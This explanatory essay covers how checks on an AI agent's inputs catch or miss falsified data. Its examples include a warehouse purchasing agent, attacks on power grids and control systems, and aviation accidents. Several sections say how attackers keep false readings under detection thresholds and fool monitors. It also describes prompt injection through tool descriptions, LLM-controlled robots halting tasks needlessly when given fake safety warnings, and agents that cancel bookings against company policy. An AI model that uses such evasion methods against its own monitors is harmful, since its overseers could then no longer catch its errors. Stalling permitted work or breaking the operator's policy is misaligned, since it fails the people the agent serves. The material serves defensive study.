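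The best version was 93.8% accurate on 377 descriptions with injected commands and 126 without. It missed 3.5% of the injections and flagged 12.7% of the harmless tools. The code helped most clearly with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. From the descriptions alone, that model flagged every injection but also 91.3% of the harmless tools. With the code, it missed 7.4% of the injections and flagged 9.5% of the harmless tools.

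If only 1% of tools had injected commands, about 7% of the best version's alarms would be real. This may be acceptable because a company needs to check each tool only when adding or updating it, and 100 tools would give staff about 13 alarms to review. The method needs access to the code, which many online services don't provide. It also assumes that the code is harmless, so a tool that openly describes harmful behaviour passes because its description and code agree. In two cases, the injected command disrupted the checking model, so that model needs protection from the text it reads.

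### Limits on what the agent may do

The last two requests in the table require a different kind of protection. Whether the agent should email the supplier list depends on what its user authorised, which can't be determined by predicting stock or deliveries. The company can prevent the purchasing agent from sending email to unapproved addresses, or let it order only from the supplier the user chose. These limits work even if the agent tries to follow the injected instruction, provided ordinary software enforces them and the agent can't edit the list of approved addresses.

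Many tools do not enforce such limits by default. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service tools that carry out any correctly formatted request, even one to cancel a booking when company policy forbids it. In the airline tasks it examined, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The paper proposes running fixed program checks before any call that changes data. In those failures, agents broke the rules without any attacker involved, but the same checks would block a forbidden action that an attacker requested.

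A stricter approach is to decide the steps before the agent reads any outside data. Dhouib and colleagues cite CaMeL, a 2025 system that plans the steps from the user's request and enforces rules outside the model about which actions are permitted. An instruction hidden in a delivery notice can't add a step to such a plan. But *AgentDyn* points out that some necessary steps, such as logging in before checkout, only become apparent during the task, so a fixed plan may exclude them.

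Restricting an agent's actions doesn't correct the facts it acts on. A false count of 900 still leads the purchasing agent to order too few units. Only a check on the count itself would stop this order, because it goes to an approved supplier, for an ordinary amount, at the user's request.

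## False inputs that a check cannot see

If false inputs fit together exactly as true ones would, the residual is normal and no threshold will catch them. Suppose the shelves in the stock example hold the predicted 800 units, and a thief adds 100 to both the receiving log and the stock reading. The agent sees 220 units received and a stock of 900, and the model predicts 830 + 220 − 150 = 900. The residual is zero, and the agent orders 100 units when the company needs 200.

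### Errors that look like a different truth

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes the general form of this problem. A grid's control centre can't measure everything directly, so its software estimates the state x from many meter readings. In the paper's simplified model, the readings are y = Hx + e, where e is the measurement error. The software finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the overall size of the residual y − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold.

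Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The false readings are then

y + Hc = H(x + c) + e

which is what honest meters would report if the true state were x + c. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual stays the same:

(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂

This holds however large c is. A parity relation doesn't help, because its matrix V satisfies V H = 0 and so cancels Hc along with the true state.

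The thief's falsification has this form. With yesterday's stock known, the state consists of two numbers, the units that arrived and the units that went out:

| Reading | What it measures | Change if 100 more units arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving log | arrivals | +100 |
| Shipping log | shipments | 0 |
| Change in stock | arrivals − shipments | +100 |

The last column is Hc for c = (100, 0). The false records describe a day that could have happened, so no calculation on these three readings alone can rule them out. If the agent also reads the suppliers' invoices, H gains a row and the thief has to alter the invoices too.

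Even in a system with many sensors, an attacker may need to control only a few to get false inputs past a check. Liu, Ning and Reiter found that in a standard simulated grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to shift one state variable by a chosen amount.

They also describe practical obstacles to the attack. The attacker must know how the grid is currently connected, which changes often and is normally known only inside the control centre. Many of the meters are in protected buildings, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The simplified model is also less accurate for large grids. But these obstacles can be overcome. In 2015, an attack on Ukraine's power system left about 200,000 people without power for several hours. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks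 in Smart Grid*, conclude from it that attackers can watch a grid for long periods without detection and can alter the control centre's own database.

### When the model includes time

The grid software in that analysis treats each set of readings separately. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) compares such static monitors with dynamic ones, which also use the relations between readings at different times. False readings are much harder to hide from a dynamic monitor, because the false state must change over time in a way the model allows.

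They call an attack undetectable if the readings it produces are identical to those of a normal run from some other starting state. For an attacker who alters only the sensors of a linear system, the false readings have to be a<sub>k</sub> = H c<sub>k</sub> at each step k, and the false part of the state has to obey the system's own dynamics:

c<sub>k+1</sub> = A c<sub>k</sub>

In the stock equation, A = 1, so c can't change. If the stock reading was already 100 units too high when monitoring began and stays that way, the check will never detect the error. If the thief introduces the error later, the residual that day is 100. The check no longer protects against later errors if the thief can also alter the receiving log, because the model assumes the log is accurate.

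*Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) reaches the same conclusion for electricity grids and adds that a dynamic detector may need fewer measurements than a static one. But some attacks evade both types of detector. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed one that steals water from a reservoir in a simulated supply network and hides the loss with false readings.

Their attacker knows the whole system and its state at every moment. A replay attack requires much less knowledge. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) describes an attacker who records the system's real output and then plays it back repeatedly to the controller. The recording fits the model because it came from the real system.

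The start of a replay can still be visible in the residuals. If the agent's last estimate is 830 units and the recorded week begins at 640, the first residual is about −190. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that if the combined system of filter and controller is unstable, the mismatch between the replay and the current estimate grows until the check catches it. If the system is stable, the mismatch fades and the residuals look like those of the original recording. The detector then raises alarms no more often than it would without an attack.

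### Staying just below the threshold

An attacker who can't make the readings fit perfectly can still use the error the check tolerates. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, a thief who controls only the stock reading can calculate each day's prediction and report 12 units more. The next day's prediction starts from the false count, so the errors add up. After 30 days, the reported stock is about 360 units too high without ever having triggered an alarm.

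Knowing the prediction makes a thief much harder to catch. The same rule takes two days on average to catch a thief who removes 12 units a day without changing the stock reading, because ordinary breakage and misplacement soon push the residual past the limit. A thief who replaces the reading removes this random variation from it, so the variation can no longer trigger the check.

A CUSUM reduces the harm. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, the total of the scaled residuals over N days can't exceed 5 + 0.5N without an alarm. With a standard deviation of 4 units, the largest hidden error is therefore

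4 × (5 + 0.5N) units

which is 80 units after 30 days. Over a year, the three-standard-deviation rule allows an error of 4,380 units and the CUSUM allows 750. Neither limit stops growing, because the stock equation carries every past error forward.

Murguia and Ruths analysed these zero-alarm attacks for systems in which past errors fade, such as a chemical reactor that settles back to a steady temperature. If a fifth of the error fades at each step and the attacker adds 1 degree each time, the error levels off at 1 / 0.2 = 5 degrees. They derived an upper bound on the final error for two detectors, one that tests d² against a threshold T and a CUSUM on d² with bias b. The bound for the threshold test is √(T/b) times the bound for the CUSUM. In their simulated reactor, with both detectors set to a 2% false-alarm rate, this ratio was √(9.83/6) = 1.28, so the CUSUM had a much smaller advantage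 than in the stock example.

Attacking the CUSUM also requires more knowledge. To use all the available room, the attacker must know the current value of the sum, which depends on every residual since the last reset. Murguia and Ruths consider this an inherent security advantage, although their bound assumes that the attacker knows the sum.

Tunga and colleagues found that a windowed test falls between these two detectors and approaches the CUSUM as the window gets longer. The damage also depends on how the attacker divides the error among the sensors. In the researchers' reactor simulation, the worst division did 163% more damage than an equal one.

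They also point out that an attack can trigger alarms and still stay hidden, as long as it triggers them no more often than normal noise would. Without additional checks, such an attack can do unlimited harm. An alarm limits the damage only if someone investigates it. For example, the three-standard-deviation rule raises a false alarm about once a year. A thief could falsify one count a year by 400 units, and the error would remain in the records if staff assumed that the alarm was the usual false one.

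### Residuals that are too regular

A residual of exactly 12 units every day never exceeds the threshold, but it doesn't look like noise. Twelve counts in a row would fall on the same side of the prediction by chance only about once in 2,000 sequences.

Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, use two standard statistical tests to look for such patterns. The signed-rank test ranks the residuals by size and checks whether positive and negative ones have similar total ranks. The runs test counts how often the residuals switch between rising and falling. They simulated a small ground vehicle with a falsified speed sensor and set every test to a false-alarm rate of 5%:

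| Test | No attack | Residuals lean to one side | Residuals follow a repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| Runs | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Single-reading threshold | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CUSUM | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The figures are alarm rates, so the two ordinary tests missed both attacks. Bonczek and colleagues then falsified the heading sensor of a real vehicle. Both kinds of attack led the vehicle into a restricted area without increasing the threshold test's alarm rate, but the matching randomness test raised many more alarms than usual.

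An attacker who knows about the randomness tests can still push the residual to the limit on about 29% of steps in a long window, because the largest 29% of the residuals account for half of the total rank. Under the 12-unit rule, the tests therefore cut the hidden error from 12 units a day to about 3.5. The signed CUSUM already limits the error to 2 units a day in the long run, so the randomness tests would not lower the worst case further. They are more useful against attackers who don't know which tests the company runs.

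### Stealth against every possible test

Each of these limits applies to a particular test, so a better test might catch the attack. Researchers again use the KL divergence, this time between the normal and attacked readings, to measure how hard an attack is for any test to detect. Murguia and Ruths credit Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta with using it to calculate how far an attacker can distort a state estimate without being detected.

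Suppose a test has false-alarm rate A and detection rate D. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use a standard result from information theory:

A ln(A / D) + (1 − A) ln[(1 − A) / (1 − D)] ≤ KL(normal ‖ attacked)

If the divergence is zero, D equals A for every possible test, so an alarm is no more likely during an attack than without one.

If a thief shifts each day's residual by δ units, the divergence is δ² / (2 × 4²) per day, and the daily values add up. Suppose the thief keeps the total over 30 days to at most 0.1. Any test with a 1% false-alarm rate over that month then has a detection rate of at most about 13%, and the best test for this particular shift would have a rate of only about 3%. But the thief can shift the residual by only 0.33 units a day, or about 10 units in the month, compared with 80 when hiding from the CUSUM alone.

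A thief who keeps stealing at the same rate also becomes steadily easier to detect, because with a fixed total divergence the hidden error grows only with the square root of time. It takes 120 days to double from 10 units to 20.

Neither point applies to a thief who alters both the receiving log and the stock reading. The residuals then have exactly their normal distribution, so their divergence is zero whether the error is 100 units or 1,000. To detect the theft, the check has to use information other than the residuals. For example, it might flag a delivery of 220 units from suppliers who normally send about 120.

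### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues study attackers who also avoid this kind of clue. An illusory attack lowers the agent's reward as far as possible while keeping the KL divergence of its whole history of observations and actions below a chosen limit. A perfect illusory attack has zero divergence.

They illustrate this with a one-step game. The game starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose an action that suits the state. Without an attack, the agent's expected reward is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces it to 0. But the agent then sees the first state in two-thirds of games instead of one-third, and it can notice this change over many games.

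A perfect illusory attacker always lies about the first state but lies about the second only half the time. The agent then sees the second state in 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of games, the same proportion as without an attack. The agent's expected reward is 1/6, so the attacker does slightly less damage than it could if it didn't have to stay undetectable. Each false report is believable on its own, and so is the complete record.

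The main experiments used four standard simulated control tasks. The agents had a detector that learns the normal dynamics and runs a CUSUM on its anomaly scores, with a false-alarm rate of 3% per run. Ordinary attacks change the readings to do as much harm as possible, and both kinds of attack in the table had the same limit on how much they could change a reading:

| Task | Reward without attack | Reward, ordinary attack | Detected | Reward, illusory attack | Detected |
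|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| Holding a pendulum upright | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| Two-legged runner | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| One-legged hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 1.6% |

The illusory attacks did less damage than the ordinary ones but still ruined the agent's performance. The detector almost never caught them, partly because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted them to its sensitivity in each task. A better detector might catch some of them.

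The detector could not catch perfect illusory attacks, in which the agent received readings from an imaginary machine that followed the same physics and responded to its actions, while the real machine did something else. It flagged about 3% of these runs, the same as its false-alarm rate. The pole-balancing reward fell from 500 to 30, but the hopper's fell only from 958 to 679. There was no practical limit on how far these attacks could change the readings.

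People did no better than the detector. Ten graduate students watched a normal video of the cart or the pendulum, then judged whether other short videos showed the same system. They marked 81% to 83% of the ordinary attacks as different, but only 32% of the illusory attacks, about the same as the 34% of normal videos they marked as different. Ten people are too few to show that illusory attacks are impossible to spot, but these students showed no sign of spotting them.

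The attacker in these experiments has to know the system's dynamics and control everything the agent observes. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the agent judges its own success from the same false readings. A company has other evidence, such as a customer's complaint that a product is out of stock when the records show 900 units, but that evidence may arrive only after the damage. The researchers conclude that software defences may not be enough and recommend protecting the channels that carry the readings.

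### Readings the attacker cannot reach

Trusted readings, which the attacker can't alter, limit which false states can go undetected. A hidden manipulation has the form a = Hc, and its entry for each trusted reading must be zero. If the trusted readings alone determine the state, only c = 0 meets this condition, so no hidden manipulation is possible.

In the warehouse, protecting the shipping log and the stock reading is enough. The thief can't alter them to match a false receiving log, so any change to the receiving log produces a residual. If the company protected only the stock reading, the thief could add 100 to both logs without producing a residual, but the agent would still order the right amount because its order depends only on the stock. A company that can't protect everything should start with the readings that its costliest decisions depend on.

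Protection means locked or tamper-resistant equipment and a connection separate from the ordinary network, and the company has to maintain both.

Digital signatures take less work than model-based checks, and they reveal whether someone has changed a message in transit. But Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that such methods fail against insiders with legitimate access, as in an attack on the water system in Maroochy, Australia. They also fail when the attacker acts on the physical process. If someone holds an ice pack against the temperature probe in the cold room, the probe sends a correctly signed report that the food is cold.

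### Random changes to the agent's own actions

A replayed recording can't respond to something the agent does now. Mo and Sinopoli used this fact in *Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (2009), and control engineers call the resulting method physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) explains that the check then tests whether the system responds to this signal as the model predicts.

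*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives a simple form of the residual. The check predicts each reading z from the previous reading, the planned command u and the random addition φ:

r<sub>k+1</sub> = z<sub>k+1</sub> − A z<sub>k</sub> − B(u<sub>k</sub> + φ<sub>k</sub>)

Without an attack, only the ordinary disturbance w remains. During a replay, a controller that calculates u from the latest reading repeats the planned commands it gave during the recording. Without φ, the residual would therefore look normal. But the recording contains the effect of an old random addition, φ′, while the check subtracts the new one:

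r = w + B(φ′ − φ)

If w has variance W and each random addition has variance U, the variance of a single residual rises from W to W + 2B²U.

The purchasing agent could do this by randomly raising or lowering each order by a few units. Suppose deliveries normally differ from orders with a standard deviation of 4 units, and the agent's random changes have the same standard deviation. During a replay of old delivery records, the variance of the difference rises from 16 to 48. Each delivery then has an 8.3% chance of differing from its order by more than the 12-unit limit, instead of 0.27%, so the check takes 12 deliveries on average to catch the replay. With random changes twice as large, it takes about three.

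These changes move the agent's orders away from the best amount, by about 3 units on average for the smaller changes and about 6 for the larger ones. Engineers usually measure this loss in performance with a weighted average of the squared errors and the squared control effort. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* describes choosing the signal that gives the highest detection probability within a fixed limit on the loss. Other designs use different kinds of signal. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* adds a randomly delayed copy of the estimated state, and *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) combines random noise with randomly dropped commands.

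A robot could use the same method to test a camera by moving its arm slightly at random moments and checking that the image shows each movement. A replayed video would not show these movements. The test takes time and may be unsafe while the robot is holding something fragile.

Watermarking is weaker against an attacker who modifies live readings instead of replacing them. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, against the attacker they model, a monitor with test signals is no more powerful than a dynamic monitor without them. In a linear system, the response to the test signal and the attacker's false change add together, so the attacker doesn't need to know the signal. For example, if the agent randomly orders 203 units instead of 200 and the attacker adds 100 to both the real receiving log and the real stock reading, the extra 3 units still show up in both. The agent can conclude from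 them only that the records are current.

### Surprise audits

A physical count of the shelves doesn't depend on the receiving log, the stock reading or the stock equation, so it can expose all of the manipulations described above, including an error that was already present when monitoring began. The count and an accurate report from the same day should differ only by small mistakes, so even a moderate falsification is visible.

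Suppose the company counts each product with a probability of 5% a day, chosen independently each day. The chance that a falsification lasts 30 days without a count is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. At the earlier price of $20 per count, this costs an average of $1 a day for each product, or $1,000 a day for a warehouse with 1,000 products. Reducing the 21% to 1% would require a daily probability of about 14% and cost nearly three times as much. The company could count more often where a false figure would be most expensive.

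Counting every 20 days on a fixed schedule would take the same work, but a thief who knew the schedule could correct the records just before each count. The choice must therefore be random, and the list must not appear in any system the thief can read. The person who counts must be independent of the people who keep the records.

Audits work best together with a good statistical test, which limits how much a thief can hide before the next count. With a 5% chance of a count each day, the first count comes after 20 days on average. By then, a thief who stays just below the three-standard-deviation rule has built up an average error of 240 units, while the CUSUM would limit it to 60.

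## What to do after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the agent responds to it sensibly. Schiaparelli's computer detected a mismatch between its sensors, but the only response its designers had given it was to keep using the radar.

### Choosing a response

In the stock example, the model predicts 800 units and the warehouse tool reports 900, so the agent doesn't know whether to order 200 units or 100. It has six main options:

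| Response | When it fits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Query the tool again | The fault may be temporary | The database itself is wrong |
| Use another source | An independent source covers the same quantity | Both sources share an origin |
| Continue on the prediction | The reading is probably at fault and the model is accurate | The wait is long, or the model's own inputs are false |
| Take only reversible actions | Part of the task can't wait | Small steps add up to something that nobody can undo |
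| Stop | Doing nothing is safe for a while | The machine is in flight, or the delay is costly |
| Ask a person | Someone has the time and information to decide | The person is unprepared or gets too many requests |

Querying again is easy, so it usually comes first, but the agent should limit the number of attempts. Suppose a broken tool returns random numbers between 0 and 1,200, and a reading passes the check if it is within 12 units of the prediction. About 2% of the readings will pass, so an agent that keeps querying until one does has about a 65% chance of accepting a meaningless reading within 50 attempts.

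The agent can sometimes act on what the conflicting figures have in common. If the company needs 1,000 units in stock and the shelves hold either 800 or 900, it needs at least 100 more. The agent can order 100 now and decide about the other 100 after a recount.

The purchasing agent can safely stop, but only for a few days, because 800 units last just over five days if the company ships 150 a day and orders nothing. A lander or an aircraft can't stop, so its designers have to prepare some other response in advance.

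### How long a prediction lasts

If the stock reading is probably wrong and the receiving and shipping logs are probably right, the agent can ignore the reading and calculate the stock from the logs. The unrecorded changes then accumulate. They have a standard deviation of 4 units a day, and because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation after n days is

4√n units

Suppose the agent can tolerate an error of 40 units, and this limit must be at least two standard deviations. The agent can continue for n days as long as 2 × 4√n is at most 40, which gives 25 days. If it starts from the Kalman filter's estimate, which is uncertain by about 2 units, it has 24 days. On the last day, the chance that the error exceeds 40 units is about 5%.

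The time allowed grows with the square of the tolerance, so an agent that can accept an error of only 20 units has 6 days. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the unrecorded changes average zero. If 2 units go missing each day, the error after n days has a steady part of 2n as well as the random part, and the time allowed falls from 25 days to 8.

Other predictions become inaccurate much faster. A robot that loses its position sensor can estimate its position from its measured acceleration. If the accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the estimate is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

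None of these limits applies if the prediction uses the false figure. For example, an unrecorded delivery of 100 units makes the prediction 100 units too low from the first day. The agent should therefore use fault isolation before deciding to continue on a prediction. When it starts, it should also set an expiry date and a rule for what to do when that date arrives.

### Qantas Flight 72

A badly designed expiry rule contributed to an accident on 7 October 2008. An Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers abruptly pushed the nose down, and almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

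The computers were responding to false readings of the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, so the computers are designed to lower the nose. They received three readings of the angle, one from each unit, and compared each with the median 25 times a second. Normally they used the average of the first two. When a reading was too far from the median, they followed two rules:

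- If it was one of the first two, they held the last good value and used it for 1.2 seconds.
- If any reading stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they rejected its source for the rest of the flight.

After the 1.2 seconds, the computers went back to the current readings and accepted the first sample without comparing it with the median. This was safe if the fault lasted, because the one-second rule would already have removed the faulty source.

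But the faulty unit on Flight 72 sent short spikes. In Airbus's reconstruction of the first dive, one spike started the hold and ended within a second, so the unit stayed in use. A second spike was present when the hold expired. The computers averaged that spike's 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 degrees from the other unit, got about 26 degrees, and reacted as if the aircraft were close to stalling. The captain's attempts to raise the nose had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

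The median of the three readings would have excluded the spike, but the designers had avoided using it because two of the sensors are close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would then exclude the correct reading from the left.

The rules worked for sudden jumps, steady drifts and single spikes. The failure required two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB found no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which the rules had caused a dive, and a similar series of spikes in 2006 had no reported effect on the flight path. The investigators recommend that designers examine how a system handles different input values in each mode, and especially during changes between modes.

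### When to trust a source again

A safer rule would compare the reading with the others when the hold ends and extend the hold if it still disagrees. It would also count alarms, because a source that fails for half a second twenty times in two minutes is no more trustworthy than one that fails once for ten seconds, yet only the second would have triggered the one-second rule. The ATSB mentions that limiting how fast each reading can change, or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, might also have helped.

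A few correct readings are weak evidence that an intermittent fault is gone. Suppose there is a 50% chance after an alarm that the stock tool has a fault that makes one reading in five wrong. If it does, the chance of ten correct readings in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten correct readings lower the probability of a fault from 50% to about 10%, and twenty lower it to about 1%.

Restarting a source can also give false confidence. The air data unit on Flight 72 was the same one that had produced the spikes in 2006. It had worked normally after a restart, and nobody found the underlying weakness.

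An agent that has been relying on its prediction will also have trouble judging whether the source has recovered. After 16 days, the prediction has a standard deviation of 16 units, so a limit of three standard deviations has widened from 12 units to 48. A stock reading 30 units too high would probably pass. A hand count solves this because it doesn't depend on the prediction.

Normal values after an alarm are even weaker evidence that a source is safe when someone may have corrupted it deliberately, because a thief can leave the records alone until the agent trusts them again. In that case, the company should find out how the false value got in and close that route before it restores the source.

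### Air France 447

Handing a problem to a person works only if that person can understand it in the time available. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night. The speed readings became inconsistent. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the flight control system as "reacting as designed" when it rejected the readings, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust control, and switched to a mode with fewer protections.

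The captain was resting, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand. One of them raised the nose too far and kept it up. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside the limits of safe flight. It stalled and hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, identifies many causes, including the pilots' actions and poor coordination between them. According to the report, the aircraft's software had detected inconsistent speeds, but no message clearly told the pilots. The messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable speed readings during a high-altitude flight.

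The false speeds lasted only 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 seconds on the right. An aircraft held at a suitable pitch and thrust keeps a roughly predictable speed, so briefly continuing on a predicted speed might have been safer than handing control to the pilots immediately. The autopilot had no mode for this, and the co-pilots did not use the procedure for unreliable speeds.

The stall warning made matters worse by stopping when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software treated angle-of-attack readings below that speed as invalid. Lowering the nose, the correct action, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. On at least two occasions the pilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A check that can no longer test its input should report this, because people may take silence to mean the problem is over.

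A useful request for help from the purchasing agent would give the reported count of 900, the predicted count of 800 and the records behind the prediction. It would also state which order is on hold, the deadline for a decision, and what the agent will do if nobody answers. Ordering 100 units is a reasonable default because both counts support it.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many alarms may start to ignore them, as Axelsson warned about intrusion detectors. On Flight 72, the crew received a stream of mostly false warnings for the rest of the flight and couldn't silence them. The ATSB concluded that this added to their workload and would have made them less willing to trust the aircraft's systems. But it considered the number of messages less important than the absence of the one that would have helped, a warning that the air data part of the first unit had failed.

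A similar failure on another Qantas A330 two months later supports this. By then, Airbus had issued a procedure for it. The crew switched off the faulty air data after 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a dive.

On Air France 447, another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the main stall warning. The BEA could not rule out that this alert kept the crew from noticing the stall warning. Alternatively, the pilots may have heard the stall warning and not believed it. In earlier incidents with false speed readings, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant.

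A company can send staff fewer messages by grouping alarms by probable cause. If a scanner adds 20 units to the count of each of 100 products, staff should get one message about the scanner. Ordinary software can handle routine cases by repeating the query or scheduling a recount, and refer a case to a person only when the remaining uncertainty affects a costly decision.

### Alarms as a target

An attacker who can't get a false input past the check can still use the check to disrupt the agent. If every alarm stops the purchasing agent, someone who wants the company to run out of stock only needs to send an absurd count every day. An attacker can also make a correct source look faulty so that the agent switches to one the attacker controls.

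False safety warnings can have the same effect on robots. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested four vision-language models as the controller of a simulated household robot. Each model received an image of the room, a task and a transcript of nearby speech. The researchers inserted short, ordinary safety warnings into the transcript. With the most effective warnings and no defence, the models stopped the robot in about 68% of trials on average.

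The researchers then tried six sets of defensive instructions, such as telling the model to act only on repeated warnings or only on ones that the image supported. The best set reduced the average to 9%. However, models that no longer stopped the robot often interrupted the task in other ways, such as calling a person or repeatedly acknowledging the warning. One model, told to treat all audio as unreliable, stopped in 10% of trials but failed to get on with its task in 98%, which was 31.5 percentage points more than without false warnings.

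Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. This is truer of some models than others. Google's Gemini-3-Flash was disrupted in only 5% of trials with the same instruction to distrust audio, compared with 77% without a defence. But a robot given this instruction is hardly safer, because it may also ignore a shouted warning about a real danger. With the instruction, all four models scored below 7% on the measure of response to genuine hazards.

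The problem does not seem to come mainly from safety training. When the researchers tested a version of one model without that training, the robot stopped in about the same share of trials (14.5%, compared with 13.8%).

These experiments tested single decisions in software, with no physical robot, and all the defences were changes to the prompt. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying the speaker before the words reach the model, or giving safety decisions to a separate system, but they tested neither. A plausibility check could help by comparing a warning with other evidence, such as a motor's temperature reading. Several warnings through one microphone should count as one source. While the agent checks, it can slow down or pause briefly, as long as the pause has a time limit and a physical emergency stop still works immediately.

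### Recovery plans from a language model

The responses so far are ones that a designer can list in advance. In a factory or chemical plant, a fault may need a combination of changes that nobody has written down. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, use language models to propose these changes but don't let them carry any out. Their system works as follows:

1. Ordinary monitoring software detects a fault and identifies it.
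2. A language model reads a structured description of the plant and chooses a safe operating state to aim for.
3. A second language model proposes settings for the pumps, valves or controllers.
4. A simulator predicts what those settings would do, and fixed rules test the result against the plant's safety limits.
5. If the proposal passes, the system applies it. If not, the models receive the reason and try again.
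6. If the models run out of attempts or time, a conventional safety system takes over.

The researchers tested this on two simulated plants, one that mixes liquids in tanks and one that runs a chemical reaction. Faults included leaks, worn pumps and a cooling valve stuck nearly closed. In one run, deposits in the cooling system weakened the reactor's cooling until the temperature passed its safety limit. The approved plan reduced the flow of chemicals into the reactor, which lowered production but also the heat.

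| Model | Mixing plant | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60 of 60 runs | 28 of 30 runs |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 of 60 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

In the reactor tests, a run that needed the conventional fallback counted as a failure, even if the plant stayed safe. Both models are small and old, so current ones would probably do better.

GPT-4o-mini's errors show why a proposal needs a separate check. In the mixing plant, the model never left out a necessary pump or valve, but when a pump was worn, 71 of the 184 devices it switched on should have stayed off. Feedback often corrected occasional mistakes but was less effective when the model misunderstood the situation. With the stuck cooling valve, for example, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 4 of 10 runs, and no run that needed a second attempt recovered.

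*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), by the same researchers, compares two ways to approve a proposal. A set of rules can check almost instantly whether a valve named in the proposal exists and whether the plant allows the next step, but not whether the plan will work. For example, a target temperature may be within the permitted range but unreachable because the cooling is already at its maximum. A simulator can detect this, but it takes longer, so the system has time for fewer attempts. It helps to tell the model which limit its plan broke and by how much.

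The tutorial advises against using a language model when existing rules already cover the faults or the plant needs a response within milliseconds. In the experiments, full runs averaged about 33 to 52 seconds, which is acceptable for a slow chemical process or a warehouse but far too slow for controlling an aircraft's pitch.

The simulator can only test a plan against faults that someone has modelled. It also relies on the monitoring software to identify the right fault, as Vyas and colleagues assumed it would in their experiments. If a false sensor reading leads to the wrong diagnosis, the simulator will test the plan against the wrong fault and may approve one that would be harmful in the real situation.

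One remedy is to test each plan against every explanation that fits the alarms. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes an order of 350 units while the count is in doubt. If the shelves hold 800 units, the order brings the total to 1,150, which is within their capacity of 1,200. If they hold 900, the total would be 1,250, so the program should reject the order. An order of 100 units passes in both cases.

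## Testing a check before relying on it

A false-alarm rate such as the stock check's 0.27% is only a calculation until someone tests the check. The test should have four stages:

1. Run the check on readings known to be correct and record the residuals.
2. Add errors of known size and type to the same readings.
3. Repeat both under legitimate changes in conditions, such as a busy season or a software update, without adjusting the threshold.
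4. Have someone who knows how the check works try to get false readings past it.

The clean runs measure the false-alarm rate, but only for the conditions in which the company collected the readings. Showing that the rate is low also takes many readings. If n independent correct readings trigger no alarms, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A thousand readings without an alarm therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 0.3%, and it would take about 30,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.01%.

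The added errors give a detection rate for each error size. With its 12-unit limit, the stock check should catch about 16% of single 8-unit errors, 50% of 12-unit errors and 98% of 20-unit errors. An average over all sizes would mostly reflect which sizes the tester chose. The tester should also corrupt each input in turn and include swapped labels, missing fields and repeated old records. The results apply only to the kinds of error tested.

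Adding errors to recorded data tests the alarm but not the response, because the later records would have been different if the agent had ordered 100 units instead of 200. To test the response, the company has to run the whole agent in a simulated warehouse.

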